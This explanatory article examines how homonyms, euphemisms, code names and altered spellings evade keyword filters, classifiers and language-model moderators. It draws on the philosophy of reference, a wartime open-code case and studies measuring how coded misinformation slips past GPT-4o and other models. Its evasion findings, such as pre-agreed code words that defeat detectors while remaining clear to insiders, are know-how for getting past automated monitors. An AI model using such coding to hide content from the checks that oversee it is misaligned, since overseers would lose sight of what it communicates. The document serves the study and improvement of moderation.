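# How ambiguous words and names get past AI monitors and content filters

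## What is a referent, and how can a filter get it wrong?

A content filter is an automated system that blocks, removes or flags text. A monitor is a system, often itself a language model, that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or reasoning for signs of harm. Both rely on words as evidence, but whether a message is harmful depends mostly on what the words are about. Philosophers and linguists call the person, thing or act that a word or name picks out on a given occasion its referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between tokens, such as a single use of a name, and objects or properties. One word can have different referents on different occasions, so a filter can identify a word correctly and still misjudge the message, letting something harmful through or blocking something harmless.

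### The doll letters

People exploited this looseness long before filters became automatic. Early in 1942, American postal censors intercepted an undeliverable letter from Springfield, Ohio, to a Señora Inez Lopez de Molinali in Buenos Aires. The writer, apparently a Mrs Mary Wallace, described her three Irish dolls: "an old fisherman with a net over his back", an old woman carrying wood, and a little boy. The contents puzzled the censors, who gave the letter to the FBI. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* recounts that four more such letters surfaced by August, each with a different woman's signature. When agents interviewed the five women, each recognised her signature but denied writing the letter. All five collected dolls and had corresponded with Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer who had close ties to Japan before the war.

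FBI cryptographers concluded that Dickinson had used an "open code", which replaces whole words with others so the message still looks like ordinary correspondence. They took the dolls to be US Navy ships under repair on the West Coast. The fisherman was an aircraft carrier behind an anti-submarine net, the old woman was a battleship with a wooden deck, and the little boy was a destroyer.

No jury considered this reading, because in July 1944 Dickinson agreed to plead guilty to breaking the wartime censorship rules in a deal that dropped the espionage charge. The judge gave her the maximum sentence of ten years and a $10,000 fine. Smithsonian Magazine describes the alleged meanings as circumstantial, and the firmer evidence had little to do with dolls. The signatures were forged, the typewriters belonged to hotels where the Dickinsons had rented them, and the postmarks matched the couple's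 travels.

Still, suppose the FBI read the letters correctly. Then the word "doll" had a form, a string of four letters, and an ordinary meaning, a toy figure. It also had an intended referent, the thing the writer meant her reader to understand, which was a ship. A clerk checking the passage about the dolls against a list of forbidden words such as "battleship" and "destroyer" would have found nothing. A dictionary would not have helped, because it gives only the ordinary meaning, which was innocent. That innocent sense is the word's cover meaning, and the hidden sense is its coded meaning. Dickinson had an unusually good cover because she really did sell dolls, and the women whose names she borrowed really did collect them.

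The censors could tell that something was off, but not what. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes social media moderators in much the same position. A moderator can usually see that somebody is using a word euphemistically, but may not know the secret meaning, and so cannot tell whether the message breaks a rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat detection (noticing a euphemism) and identification (working out what it means) as separate tasks.

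### What a word refers to and what a speaker refers to

The standard description of the difference between what a word refers to and what its user refers to comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). In his example, two people see a man in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. The man is in fact Smith. Jones is the semantic referent, because the conventions of their shared language attach the name "Jones" to him and not to Smith. But the two people were also, in a sense, talking about Smith, which makes him the speaker's referent.

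Under Kripke's fairly strict definition, as Bianchi (2019) explains in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, a speaker refers to an object with a name when the speaker wishes to talk about that object, believes that it is the name's semantic referent, and uses the name in an assertion or some other speech act. The belief requirement is a problem for coded words. Dickinson, for example, did not think that a destroyer was a doll. Kripke knew of similar cases, such as people who call a man "the king" while knowing that he is a usurper. He left them out to keep the exposition simple, and thought that a more refined definition could admit them without much change. Coded words need that more permissive definition. Their intended referent is whatever the speaker means the audience to understand, whether or not the speaker thinks that the word fits it.

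Bianchi doubts that there are two kinds of reference. Someone who tries to email Ann but emails Bob instead has not emailed Ann in some second sense of the word, and Bianchi sees no more reason to say that the two onlookers referred to Smith. This is a fair point about the verb "refer", but a moderator doesn't need to settle it. Both sides accept that the onlookers wanted to talk about Smith, and a moderator mostly needs to know what people want to get across.

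*Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (Smit, 2018) makes an amendment that is more useful to anyone who has to interpret other people's messages. It adds a public referent, the object that best fits all the public evidence about what the speaker has in mind. That evidence includes the conventions of the language, whatever is in plain view, and whatever speaker and audience both know and rely on, which linguists call common ground. Suppose someone mentions "the richest man in the world" when Carlos Slim is the richest. Everyone present takes the speaker to mean Bill Gates, but the speaker, who is badly informed, has Warren Buffett in mind. Slim is then the semantic referent, Gates the public referent and Buffett the speaker's referent. A listener who weighed all the evidence properly would still wrongly conclude that the speaker meant Gates.

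Speakers can also depart from convention on purpose. Smit imagines two friends who call an acquaintance "Tiger Woods" because his golf has improved. Both know that they aren't talking about the real Woods. Smit argues that a sincere speaker can rationally do this, but can't rationally try to communicate while also arranging for the public evidence to mislead. I think codes are compatible with this argument, although they seem to conflict with it, because the evidence misleads outsiders and not the intended audience. Smit does note that the relevant public is always a specific audience.

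Anyone with the key to Dickinson's code had evidence that her letters referred to ships, while the censors had slightly unconvincing evidence that they referred to dolls. A filter is in the censors' position, and often has less evidence than they did, because few filters can detect that an addressee cannot be found.

### Homonyms, euphemisms, code names and entity collisions

Four kinds of case cause most of the trouble, and in some of them nobody is hiding anything. One is the homonym, a word form with two or more unrelated meanings, such as "bank" (a place for money or the side of a river). *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, contrasts homonyms with cases where a speaker means more than the words do. When one burglar tells another that the cops are around the corner, the words mean that the police are near, but the burglar means that it is time to leave.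 If the burglar says instead that the cops are inside the bank, the ambiguity is in the word itself, because English gives "bank" both meanings and the speaker only selects one.

In everyday English, a euphemism is a polite substitute. Moderation researchers use the term for any ordinary-sounding word that stands in for a sensitive one, usually to conceal it. Zhu and colleagues give as examples "pot", which can mean a container or marijuana, and "heater", which can mean a household appliance or a firearm. A euphemism that lasts long enough becomes something like a homonym. Human readers now usually understand when "pot" means marijuana, but the word still defeats a simple list of banned words.

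A code name is a label that a group agrees on for one particular person, thing or plan, whereas a euphemism covers a whole category, such as any firearm. During the Second World War, for example, the Anglo-American spy Amy Elizabeth Thorpe worked for British intelligence as "Cynthia". Dickinson's dolls come closest to code names, if each one stood for a particular ship. They were rather poor code names because an investigator could notice how the net and the wood resembled what they stood for, while the name "Cynthia" has no such resemblance to Thorpe.

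An entity collision occurs when two people, organisations or things have the same name or nearly the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a speaker who knows two people called Boris, one of them a former British prime minister, and another speaker who names a garden hedgehog Napoleon. It also reports a proposal by the philosopher David Kaplan that no two people ever really share a name. On his view, there are many distinct names with the same spelling and pronunciation, and the speaker's intention settles which one is in use. This describes the difficulty for software fairly well, because a record contains the spelling of a name but not the speaker's intention. Deciding whether two records or mentions concern the same entity is called entity resolution.

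Two other familiar terms span these categories. A dog whistle is an expression that means one thing to the public and another to an in-group. For example, a candidate might promise to protect "the old families of the valley". Most voters hear a fondness for tradition, but a few hear a promise to keep newcomers out. A dog whistle works like a euphemism, except that the speaker wants the wider public to hear the cover meaning and approve of it. Algospeak is wording that people change, by whatever method, to avoid real or supposed automated moderation. Some social media users have replaced "pandemic" with an ordinary word, "panini", and respelled "sex" as "seggs".

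Respelling is a different problem, because it changes a word's form but not its referent. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sort coded language into 11 main classes by how writers hide a meaning and how readers recover it, deliberately leaving out motive. Orthographic transformation covers altered spellings, such as "coc@!ne" for "cocaine". Conventional sign reassignment covers existing words that keep their form but take on a new meaning within a community, and a separate class covers alternative labels for specific people, organisations, platforms or products. Software can in principle recover a respelled word by swapping the symbols back for letters, but this doesn't help with "doll", because its spelling hasn't changed. The classes overlap in practice, since a single expression can combine several mechanisms.

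Language can also be hard to understand without being coded. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,744 online reviews, 900 of them with coded language, counts dialect and jargon as coded only when the writer disguises the meaning on purpose. A filter may misread a nurse's shorthand as badly as a drug dealer's slang, even though the nurse isn't trying to evade it.

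### The systems that can be misled

A keyword list, the simplest kind of filter, compares the characters in a message with a list of forbidden words, so it has access only to their form. A trained classifier scores a message after software has converted it into numbers, such as counts of its words or letter sequences, using patterns in examples that people have labelled. A language model acting as a judge receives the message with written instructions, such as a moderation policy, and returns a verdict. It can use context, but only if the context is in the text.

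A monitor checks an AI system's input, output, or written reasoning. One kind, the exchange classifier, classifies a model's answer together with the conversation before it. Another kind, the probe, is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Name-matching software compares a name, sometimes with a date of birth or an address, against the names in a set of records, such as a sanctions list.

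None of these systems takes a referent as input. Each has to infer it from something else, or do without.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers usually measure such systems by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a marketplace website receives 1,000 posts in a day, 20 of which offer drugs for sale. A filter flags all 30 posts that contain the word "pot". Fifteen of these are drug offers, and the other fifteen are about cookware and flowerpots. The filter misses the remaining five drug offers because they use some other word.

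Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

F1 is hard to inflate because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A filter that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 2%. Their ordinary average would be 0.51, but the F1 would be about 0.04. Plain accuracy, the share of posts that the filter classifies correctly, is close to useless here because the "pot" filter, which makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 posts, has the same 98% accuracy as a filter that never flags anything.

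Precision also depends on how rare the harm is. If the website grows to 10,000 posts a day with the same 20 drug offers, and the filter flags innocent posts at the same rate as before, it will raise about 153 false alarms. It will still catch 15 offers, so precision drops to about 9%.

There is often a trade-off between precision and recall. Firoozfar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mark coded expressions, harmful or not, in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. With no taxonomy of coded language in the prompt, the model's precision was 0.791 and its recall was 0.483. Adding the researchers' own taxonomy lowered precision to 0.707 and raised recall to 0.623. F1 rose from 0.599 to 0.662, but it weights precision and recall equally, and a wartime censor would weight them very differently from a shopkeeper whose cookware listings keep disappearing. The sample also had an unusually high share of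 posts with coded language (44.8%), partly because the researchers had searched for likely candidates. Such posts are presumably much rarer in ordinary traffic, where the same error rates would give a lower precision.

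## How does an ordinary word carry a meaning the filter misses?

"Ice" usually means frozen water and occasionally means methamphetamine. Both senses are well known, so a filter's trouble with the word doesn't come from obscure vocabulary. Suppose people on a large general platform write "ice" 10 million times in a month, and one use in 1,000 means the drug. Then 10,000 uses refer to methamphetamine, and the other 9,990,000 are about things like drinks, hockey, sprained ankles and winter roads.

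A keyword list that includes "ice" flags all 10 million uses of the word, which gives it perfect recall but a precision of 0.1%, while a list without it misses all 10,000 coded uses. The operator can try longer phrases, such as "buy ice", but people also buy ice for picnics, and most sentences about the drug won't contain any particular phrase. Zhu and colleagues call it "hopeless" to ban a common word that has picked up a euphemistic meaning, and they note that keyword searches produce embarrassing false positives even when the list contains only swearwords. A group that finds its euphemism on the list can also invent another, which will probably be an ordinary word too, and one that the moderators may not have noticed yet.

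### How a good reader decides

People cope with "ice" by looking at the words around it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a forum post complaining that vendors' ice is not as pure as they claim. A human reader can tell that this probably isn't about frozen water, because people who buy frozen water rarely worry about its purity. This is reasoning about probabilities, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts it into numbers:

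odds of the coded meaning = prior odds × how much likelier the context is under that meaning

The odds that a word is coded are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't. The prior odds are the odds before the reader looks at the context, and they depend on how often people in that place use the word in its coded sense. The other factor, the likelihood ratio, is how often such a context appears when the word is coded, divided by how often it appears when the word has its ordinary meaning.

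Take an invented sentence: "The ice from the new seller isn't as pure as he promised." Suppose that 2% of messages about the drug contain a complaint like this, but only one in 10,000 messages about frozen water does. The context is then 200 times likelier under the drug sense. On the general platform the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the calculation is:

1/999 × 200 ≈ 0.20

Odds of 0.20 correspond to a probability of 0.20 / 1.20, or about 17%. Counting the complaints gives the same answer. The 10,000 uses about the drug include 200 such complaints, and the 9,990,000 uses about water include 999, so about one complaint in six is about the drug. Someone who saw the sentence on this platform and knew nothing else should conclude that it was probably about frozen water, even though it sounds like a drug buyer's complaint, because the word refers to water 999 times as often as it refers to the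 drug.

If the same sentence appears on a forum where half of all uses of "ice" are coded, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The odds after reading the context are 200 to 1, so the probability that this use is coded is 99.5%. A filter that receives only the sentence can't tell the two cases apart.

The likelihood ratio can also depend on where the complaint is posted. Bartenders who buy clear ice for cocktails might often complain about its purity, so the same complaint on their forum would be much weaker evidence of drugs.

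Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If another message in the thread is 30 times more likely if the word has its drug sense, the odds on the general platform rise from 0.20 to 6, or a probability of about 86%. Multiplying by the full 30 is correct only if the two messages are independent given the word's meaning, so a second complaint about purity from the same person would add much less.

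Many contexts give almost no evidence about which sense of a word is meant. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with sentences from which they have removed the word "heroin". In one, about six overdoses in seven hours, the missing word clearly names a drug. In another, somebody asks why something is so hard to find, and the missing word could be nearly anything. A context like the second is about equally likely under either sense, so it barely changes the odds.

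### Falling back on the commonest sense

A keyword list ignores context. A trained classifier uses it, but also learns something like prior odds from its training examples. If those examples come from a general platform, a classifier that always takes "ice" to mean frozen water will be wrong about only one use in 1,000, so further training has little error left to correct. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect in older software that represents each word by a single set of numbers, called a word embedding. The many sentences about frozen water outweigh the few about the drug, so the coded sense is lost. Newer models represent a word separately in each context, which keeps the two senses distinct.

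Language models still tend to favour a word's more common sense. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tests seven models on the English words "may" and "must", each of which has two main senses. "Must" can state an obligation ("You must be home by ten") or draw a conclusion ("You must be exhausted"). The larger models trained on general text did better on the dominant sense of each word, and also favoured it. Giving the larger models more of the conversation improved their performance substantially. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) finds that when models define words with several senses, the more common senses appear more often than the rare ones, regardless of the model or the wording of the request.

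Good readers lean towards a word's most common meaning, and a classifier can reasonably do the same. But it can go wrong when the meanings occur in different proportions in its training data than in the place where it is used. A classifier trained on the general platform would give the complaint about impure ice a 17% chance of being about drugs, even on the forum where the correct probability is 99.5%. A classifier trained on that forum would rate an innocent complaint on the general platform as almost certainly about drugs.

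### Meanings that are missing from the dictionary

Language models have become very good at word sense disambiguation, the task of picking a word's meaning in a sentence from a fixed list. For years the best specialised systems scored between about 79% and 83% on the standard English test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading language models now score about 95% on a corrected version, with the best at 95.6%. Much of the remaining error may not reflect a weakness in the models, because three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately well on the hardest items. If a filter already includes the drug sense of "ice" and has a decent amount of context, choosing the right sense is probably no longer the hard part.

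But models choose from a list of senses in this test, and Philippov and colleagues describe the scores as an upper limit on what models achieve without one. The listed senses come from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings that often lacks coded ones. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 messages from cybercrime-related chats on Discord, a messaging platform. In 92 of them, at least one term had a relevant meaning that WordNet didn't list. Wiktionary, which volunteers can update at any time, lacked a relevant meaning in 73. The researchers chose these messages because they looked difficult, so the figures don't measure how common unlisted meanings are on Discord. Still, because WordNet lacked meanings needed for most of these messages, a score of 95% on its senses is little evidence that a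 model would understand messages like them.

Under Bayes' rule, a reader who has never considered a meaning gives it prior odds of zero, and the odds stay at zero even after evidence that favors it 200 to 1. The reader can avoid this only by reserving some probability for a meaning they don't know. The wartime censors did roughly this with the doll letters.

Working out a word's senses without a list is harder, and *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) reports that language models do it rather badly. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to group uses of a word by meaning, and they generally did much worse than PolyLM, a specialised system. On one dataset and one measure, no system beat simply putting every use of a word into a single group. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may well do better.

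A language model's knowledge of a word's coded sense can also go out of date. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, points out that youth slang and platform-specific vocabulary change faster than the systems that interpret them. Developers can train a policy into a model or put definitions in its prompt, but both remedies are static, so someone has to notice that a word's meaning has changed before anyone can update them.

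### What a single message leaves out

The meaning of a message sometimes depends on information that isn't in it. *Policy Over Purpose* gives the examples of "reading" and "shade" in queer communities, and of insults that friends use as a sign of closeness. These can look exactly like hostility, and the difference depends on who is speaking and their relationship to the audience. A better model can't recover that information from the message alone.

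Okatsu and colleagues tried to measure how much the missing information matters. They started with about 1.28 million Discord messages from 55 servers, which earlier researchers had found by searching for terms related to cybercrime and other harmful activity. One author picked the 100 difficult messages by hand. Three graduate students with training in language processing then wrote down what each message meant, in three stages. They first saw the message alone, then read the 20 messages before it and the 20 after, and finally could use the channel's full history, the web, online dictionaries and a language model. They couldn't revise earlier answers. Three other students compared every answer with a reference interpretation.

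When the students saw only the message, their answers matched the reference for an average of 2.7 messages out of 100. Adding the 40 neighbouring messages raised this to only 5.3, while adding the full history and outside sources raised it to 62.7. The neighbouring messages often showed the students what the conversation was about, sometimes clearly enough to reveal that it concerned a crime or an illegal sale, but not what a particular word meant. Zhu and colleagues describe the same gap between detecting a euphemism and identifying its meaning.

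GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, did far better than the students on the same text. It matched the reference for 37 messages when it saw each message alone, and for 58 when it also saw the neighbouring messages. Its training data presumably contained far more slang than the three graduate students had ever encountered. Its errors often involved coded expressions that also had a plausible literal meaning, and it sometimes gave a coherent account of that literal meaning instead. It also misread an abbreviation for an Australian department store as something to do with discounts.

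The figure of 62.7 needs some caution because the same three students settled the reference interpretations by discussion after the final stage, so at that stage they were partly being compared with themselves. An information security expert reviewed the results, which helps. The students could also consult a language model, which could have made the reference interpretations more like what a language model would write and so favoured GPT-OSS. Even so, only a very large bias could explain a rise from 5.3 to 62.7.

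The students were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. At the final stage, their confidence averaged 78.5 out of 100 for answers that matched the reference and 75.8 for answers that missed its core meaning. A moderator who settles on a wrong but sensible reading may not sense that anything is missing.

### Speakers, addressees and bystanders

Yet the people in those channels presumably understood one another most of the time. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) explains this in *Using language* by treating conversation as a joint action, like a piano duet. The speaker relies on common ground with the listener to choose words the listener will be able to interpret, and the listener relies on it to interpret them, assuming that the speaker chose them that way.

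In Clark's example, Alan asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by. Barbara is the addressee. Connie is a side participant, since she is part of the conversation but Alan isn't speaking to her at the moment. Damon is an overhearer, listening from nearby. Overhearers are bystanders if they are openly present and eavesdroppers if the speaker doesn't know about them. Alan has to make sure that Barbara and Connie can understand him, but he has no such responsibility to Damon. If he wants to hide his meaning from Damon, he can ask Barbara whether she saw "you-know-what". Barbara can work out what he means from what she and Alan both know, while Damon has to guess from the same words.

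*Common ground*, a later chapter of Clark's book, sets out three conditions for a fact to be common ground in a community. Every member must have the same piece of evidence, the evidence must indicate to each of them that all the others have it too, and it must indicate the fact. For example, a forum might have a notice at the top of every page explaining that "ice" means methamphetamine. All the members see the notice and can tell that the others see it, so any of them can write "ice" and expect the rest to understand. A police officer who finds a copy of the notice also learns the meaning, but it isn't common ground between the officer and the members, because they don't know the officer has learned it. This gives the officer an advantage until the members find out and choose another word.

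Clark distinguishes the common ground of a community, such as New Zealanders or eye doctors, from the common ground that two people build through shared experience. Outsiders usually know what kinds of things a community's members know, but few of the details. Someone who meets an eye doctor can assume she knows a lot about eye diseases, even if he can't name many himself. Moderators are often in this position. They can be fairly sure that drug dealers have words for their products without knowing what the words are.

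People can develop a private vocabulary without planning to deceive or exclude anyone. *Do You Know What I Know?*, a study of how children refer to things in conversation, describes earlier experiments in which people who had settled on an expression for an object kept using it with the same partner, even when a shorter one would have done. Psychologists call this a referential pact. Similarly, two colleagues who talk about "the Tuesday thing" for long enough have something very like a code name.

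A filter is an overhearer, and people don't write their messages to help it understand them. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on computer models of dialogue, notes that hidden overhearers can only guess at what speakers mean, and cites evidence that overhearers understand less than participants do. Software has some advantages over a human overhearer, since it can store everything people write in a channel and some classifiers read whole conversations, but it can't ask the writers what they mean.

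Common ground also explains how a sentence can be clear to its audience and unremarkable to everyone else. The recipient of a coded message may be nearly certain before reading it that "ice" means the drug. The sender can then write just "the ice is here", which gives an outsider almost no evidence about which meaning is intended.

### How much code can a reader take?

Common ground limits the writer too, because readers still have to understand the message. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) apply Clark's account to online moderation by treating the moderation system as a bystander. The writer wants human readers to understand the message and the bystander not to. Fillies and colleagues propose that the more the writer changes the wording, the harder the message becomes both to detect and to understand. The disguise therefore works only if the system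 stops detecting the message before readers stop understanding it.

To test this, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o classified all of them as misinformation. They then asked the model to list the six words in each sentence that had contributed most to its verdict. Starting with the most important words, a researcher altered each sentence at five levels, from about 10% of the wording to about 50%. The researcher used seven strategies, including respelling, abbreviation, paraphrase, pictures and code words. Applying each strategy at every level to all 20 sentences produced 700 items.

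Seven language models performed two tasks on these items. In the detection task, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the researchers took the majority verdict. In the understanding task, the model tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the results for each strategy and model. For understanding, the formula is:

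share who understand = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, α controls how steeply understanding falls, and β is the value of d at which half of the readers understand the message. A group with more common ground should have a higher β, because its members can follow a more heavily altered message. A similar curve describes detection, and its midpoint is the amount of alteration at which the model misses half of the misinformation.

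With one code word in the sentence, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reconstructed the original correctly in only 40% of cases, but it still flagged about 93% of the statements, according to the fitted detection curve. On the fitted curves, its detection rate fell to half at about 2.7 replaced words, and its ability to recover the original words fell to half at about 0.85.

The other models show the same order, as these midpoints for code words from Fillies and colleagues show:

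| Model | Replaced words at which detection falls to half | Replaced words at which recovery falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.70 (2.71 in the separate analysis) | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 0.80 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.59 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.23 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The paper reports two detection figures for GPT-4o-mini, 2.71 in its detailed analysis of that model and 3.70 in its comparison of all seven models. Both are well above 0.85, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the order.

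If these results carry over to people, outsiders stop understanding an unfamiliar code word before the detector stops flagging it. Code words are therefore little help in reaching strangers and are mainly useful with an audience that already knows what they mean. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini could reconstruct most respelled words at every level of respelling, but it still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level when the respelling didn't produce another real word.

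### How far to trust the result

The reader's task was harder than the detector's. A detector could succeed if the sentence as a whole still looked like misinformation, and replacing one word left at least nine others as evidence. The reader had to recover the exact word. A person who can't name the missing word may still get the gist, and one who offers a good synonym has understood the message but might fail a 95% similarity test. The gap between 0.85 and 2.7 therefore probably exaggerates how early outsiders lose the meaning.

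All 700 items also started out as misinformation, so the experiment could measure recall, but not how often a model would flag an innocent sentence about COVID-19 with a strange word in it. In the table, the three models that were best at recovering code words (Grok, GPT-4o and Claude) were also the first to stop detecting misinformation. This may be because some of the others were flagging sentences simply for looking odd. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag an unusual pattern without recovering its meaning, although seven models are too few to establish much.

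No human readers were tested on the COVID-19 sentences. Okatsu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since their students understood far fewer isolated messages than a language model did. If people in general are worse than models at guessing unfamiliar codes, human outsiders would lose the meaning even sooner. But the messages in that study came from real communities and were difficult by design, while a researcher made up the code words in the COVID-19 sentences.

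COVID-19 misinformation is also an unusual topic because its false claims are famous. A reader who has seen them many times can fill in a missing word from memory, and so can a model trained on them. On an obscure subject, both curves might fall faster, and it's hard to say which would fall more. The study used only English, and each curve rests on six points, including the one for unaltered sentences.

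The main limit is that the models read each sentence without context or a key to the code words, so their understanding approximates a stranger's but not the intended audience's. In the formula, an audience that has learned the code has a much higher β, so its understanding would barely fall as the number of code words rose, while the detector still would not know the code. With four levels of replacement, 80% of the statements got past GPT-4o-mini, and readers who knew all the code words would have understood every one.

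The trade-off that Fillies and colleagues describe therefore mostly affects people who want a large audience. A small group can avoid it by agreeing on its words in advance. The researchers point out that this takes effort, because somebody has to develop the code and explain it to each newcomer. If that person explains it on an open platform, moderators can read the explanation too.

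## How common is coded language on social platforms, and what gets through?

Fillies and colleagues started with sentences that GPT-4o recognised as misinformation, reworded them, and counted how many a model then missed. Researchers who study real platforms can seldom make this comparison, because they can see that somebody has replaced a word in a post but usually can't tell what the platform's filter would have done with the original.

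Altering a word gets it past a filter only if the filter would have blocked the original but allows the altered version. Most studies of real platforms count altered words without establishing either of these things. They also collect posts that are still online, so their counts leave out any altered posts that a filter caught and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Altered captions in film recaps

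*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese-language videos from 96 YouTube channels. The videos are film recaps, in which a narrator retells a film's plot over clips from it. Film plots often involve murder, drugs and police, so narrators often have reason to worry that a word will be moderated. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they have much larger audiences, so their creators probably wrote the captions with Douyin's rules in mind.

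Zhao counted only one kind of alteration, in which Latin letters replace some or all of a word's Chinese characters and hint at the pronunciation. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, a caption writes "elf" as the first character of the Chinese word followed by the letter L. Zhao used GPT-4o to identify likely alterations and suggest the originals, then checked the results by hand, which produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The count leaves out emojis, skipped words and ordinary words with a new meaning, so it is a lower bound on the algospeak in these videos. But Zhao chose film recaps because they seemed especially likely to contain algospeak, so the figures for cookery or pet videos would presumably be lower.

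About 80% of the channels altered words, but only about 15% of the videos contained an alteration. The terms in Zhao's dictionary appear about 3.3 million times in the captions, counting both altered and unaltered forms, and creators altered about 90,000 of these uses, or 2.7%. Someone could therefore cite the same study as evidence that algospeak is common or rare, depending on which figure they chose.

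The rate also varies by topic, as these figures from Zhao show:

| Topic | Altered uses | Unaltered uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.25% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.23% |
| Superlatives and rankings | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.79% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.10% |

Even for killing, the topic whose words creators altered most often, they used the plain word about 17 times for every time they altered it. All 356,856 of these unaltered uses were in videos that were still on YouTube when Zhao collected them. So using a plain word for killing evidently didn't routinely get a video removed, although YouTube may have recommended some of these videos less, and Douyin may have treated them differently.

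Zhao then tested whether two commercial services, Cizhua and Check51, would flag the original words. Both let creators check a script for risky words before posting it. Zhao took a random 5% of the caption text, restored the original words, and ran it through both services. The sample contained 171 altered words (presumably distinct words, since 5% of 90,000 altered uses would be about 4,500). At least one service flagged 61 of them, or 35.7%, and neither flagged the other 110. Most of the flags, roughly 950 from Cizhua and 3,100 from Check51, were for words that creators had not altered.

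The creators and the services therefore disagree about most of the words that either considers risky. The share of altered words that Douyin would have blocked could be higher or lower than 35.7%, because neither service is Douyin's filter. As Zhao points out, a company that sells warnings has a reason to give too many, and its software can also miss things.

It is also unclear how much a changed caption could hide, since the creators generally altered the text but not the narration. Software that transcribes the soundtrack would recover the original word without having to decode the caption. Douyin's representatives say the platform can moderate sensitive words even when users have altered them.

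### Obeying rules that may not exist

Creators disguised even harmless words, altering "first", "last" and "most" thousands of times. Zhao traces the habit to China's advertising law, which forbids absolute claims such as "the best" and which Douyin enforces against merchants. But only 498 of the videos contained a built-in advertisement, and a narrator who says that the detective was the first to arrive isn't advertising anything.

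Those 498 videos suggest that creators respond to the rule where it applies. They altered 3.0% of superlatives and rankings in videos with advertisements, compared with 2.2% in videos without them that the same channels posted on the same days. However, they altered 1.3% of words about the police in videos with advertisements and 3.3% in those without, and the overall alteration rate was also lower in videos with advertisements. Zhao had expected a higher overall rate in those videos, because a creator with a sponsor has more to lose, and has no firm explanation for the result.

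Douyin has tried to persuade users to stop using coded language. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions apply to e-commerce, not ordinary users, and that users had adopted a popular substitute for "money" in response to rumours. He blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words. Creators kept using coded language, and Zhao concludes that their beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate.

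A YouTube spokesman likewise told the BBC that the platform has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also called the idea a myth, according to *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC article republished by The Star. The article adds that the truth is more complicated. One possibility is that a platform without such a list still runs a trained classifier that gives posts with certain words a worse score. The company's denial would then be accurate, but a creator could still be right to suspect that a word had hurt a video.

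Zhao's argument builds on earlier interviews with TikTok creators, which show how people come to hold such beliefs. In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada who had reworded their videos. The interviews may not reflect how TikTok moderates videos now. Many of the creators made videos about harmless subjects, including sex education, gay and lesbian life, and books. They described losing videos or viewers without a convincing explanation, then working out by trial and error which words to avoid.

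One creator said that TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times before the eleventh attempt, which used a lot of algospeak, reached viewers. These attempts resemble an experiment, but a weak one, because recommendation systems are erratic and a person who keeps changing a video until it succeeds will naturally credit the last change. Another creator had talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others bothered to disguise the subject.

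The researchers found these people by searching TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms, so they reached creators whose reworded videos had stayed up and missed those who gave up or never reworded anything. For three of the terms, the app showed no videos, only a reminder of its rules or a crisis helpline, so someone at TikTok had evidently worked out what those three meant. Many of the creators had concluded that TikTok understood other popular substitutes too, and said they had to keep inventing new ones.

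### Counting harmful codes

Sex educators who respell words are trying to reach the public with lawful messages. Other writers use the same methods to spread abuse, so a count of altered words doesn't separate the two groups.

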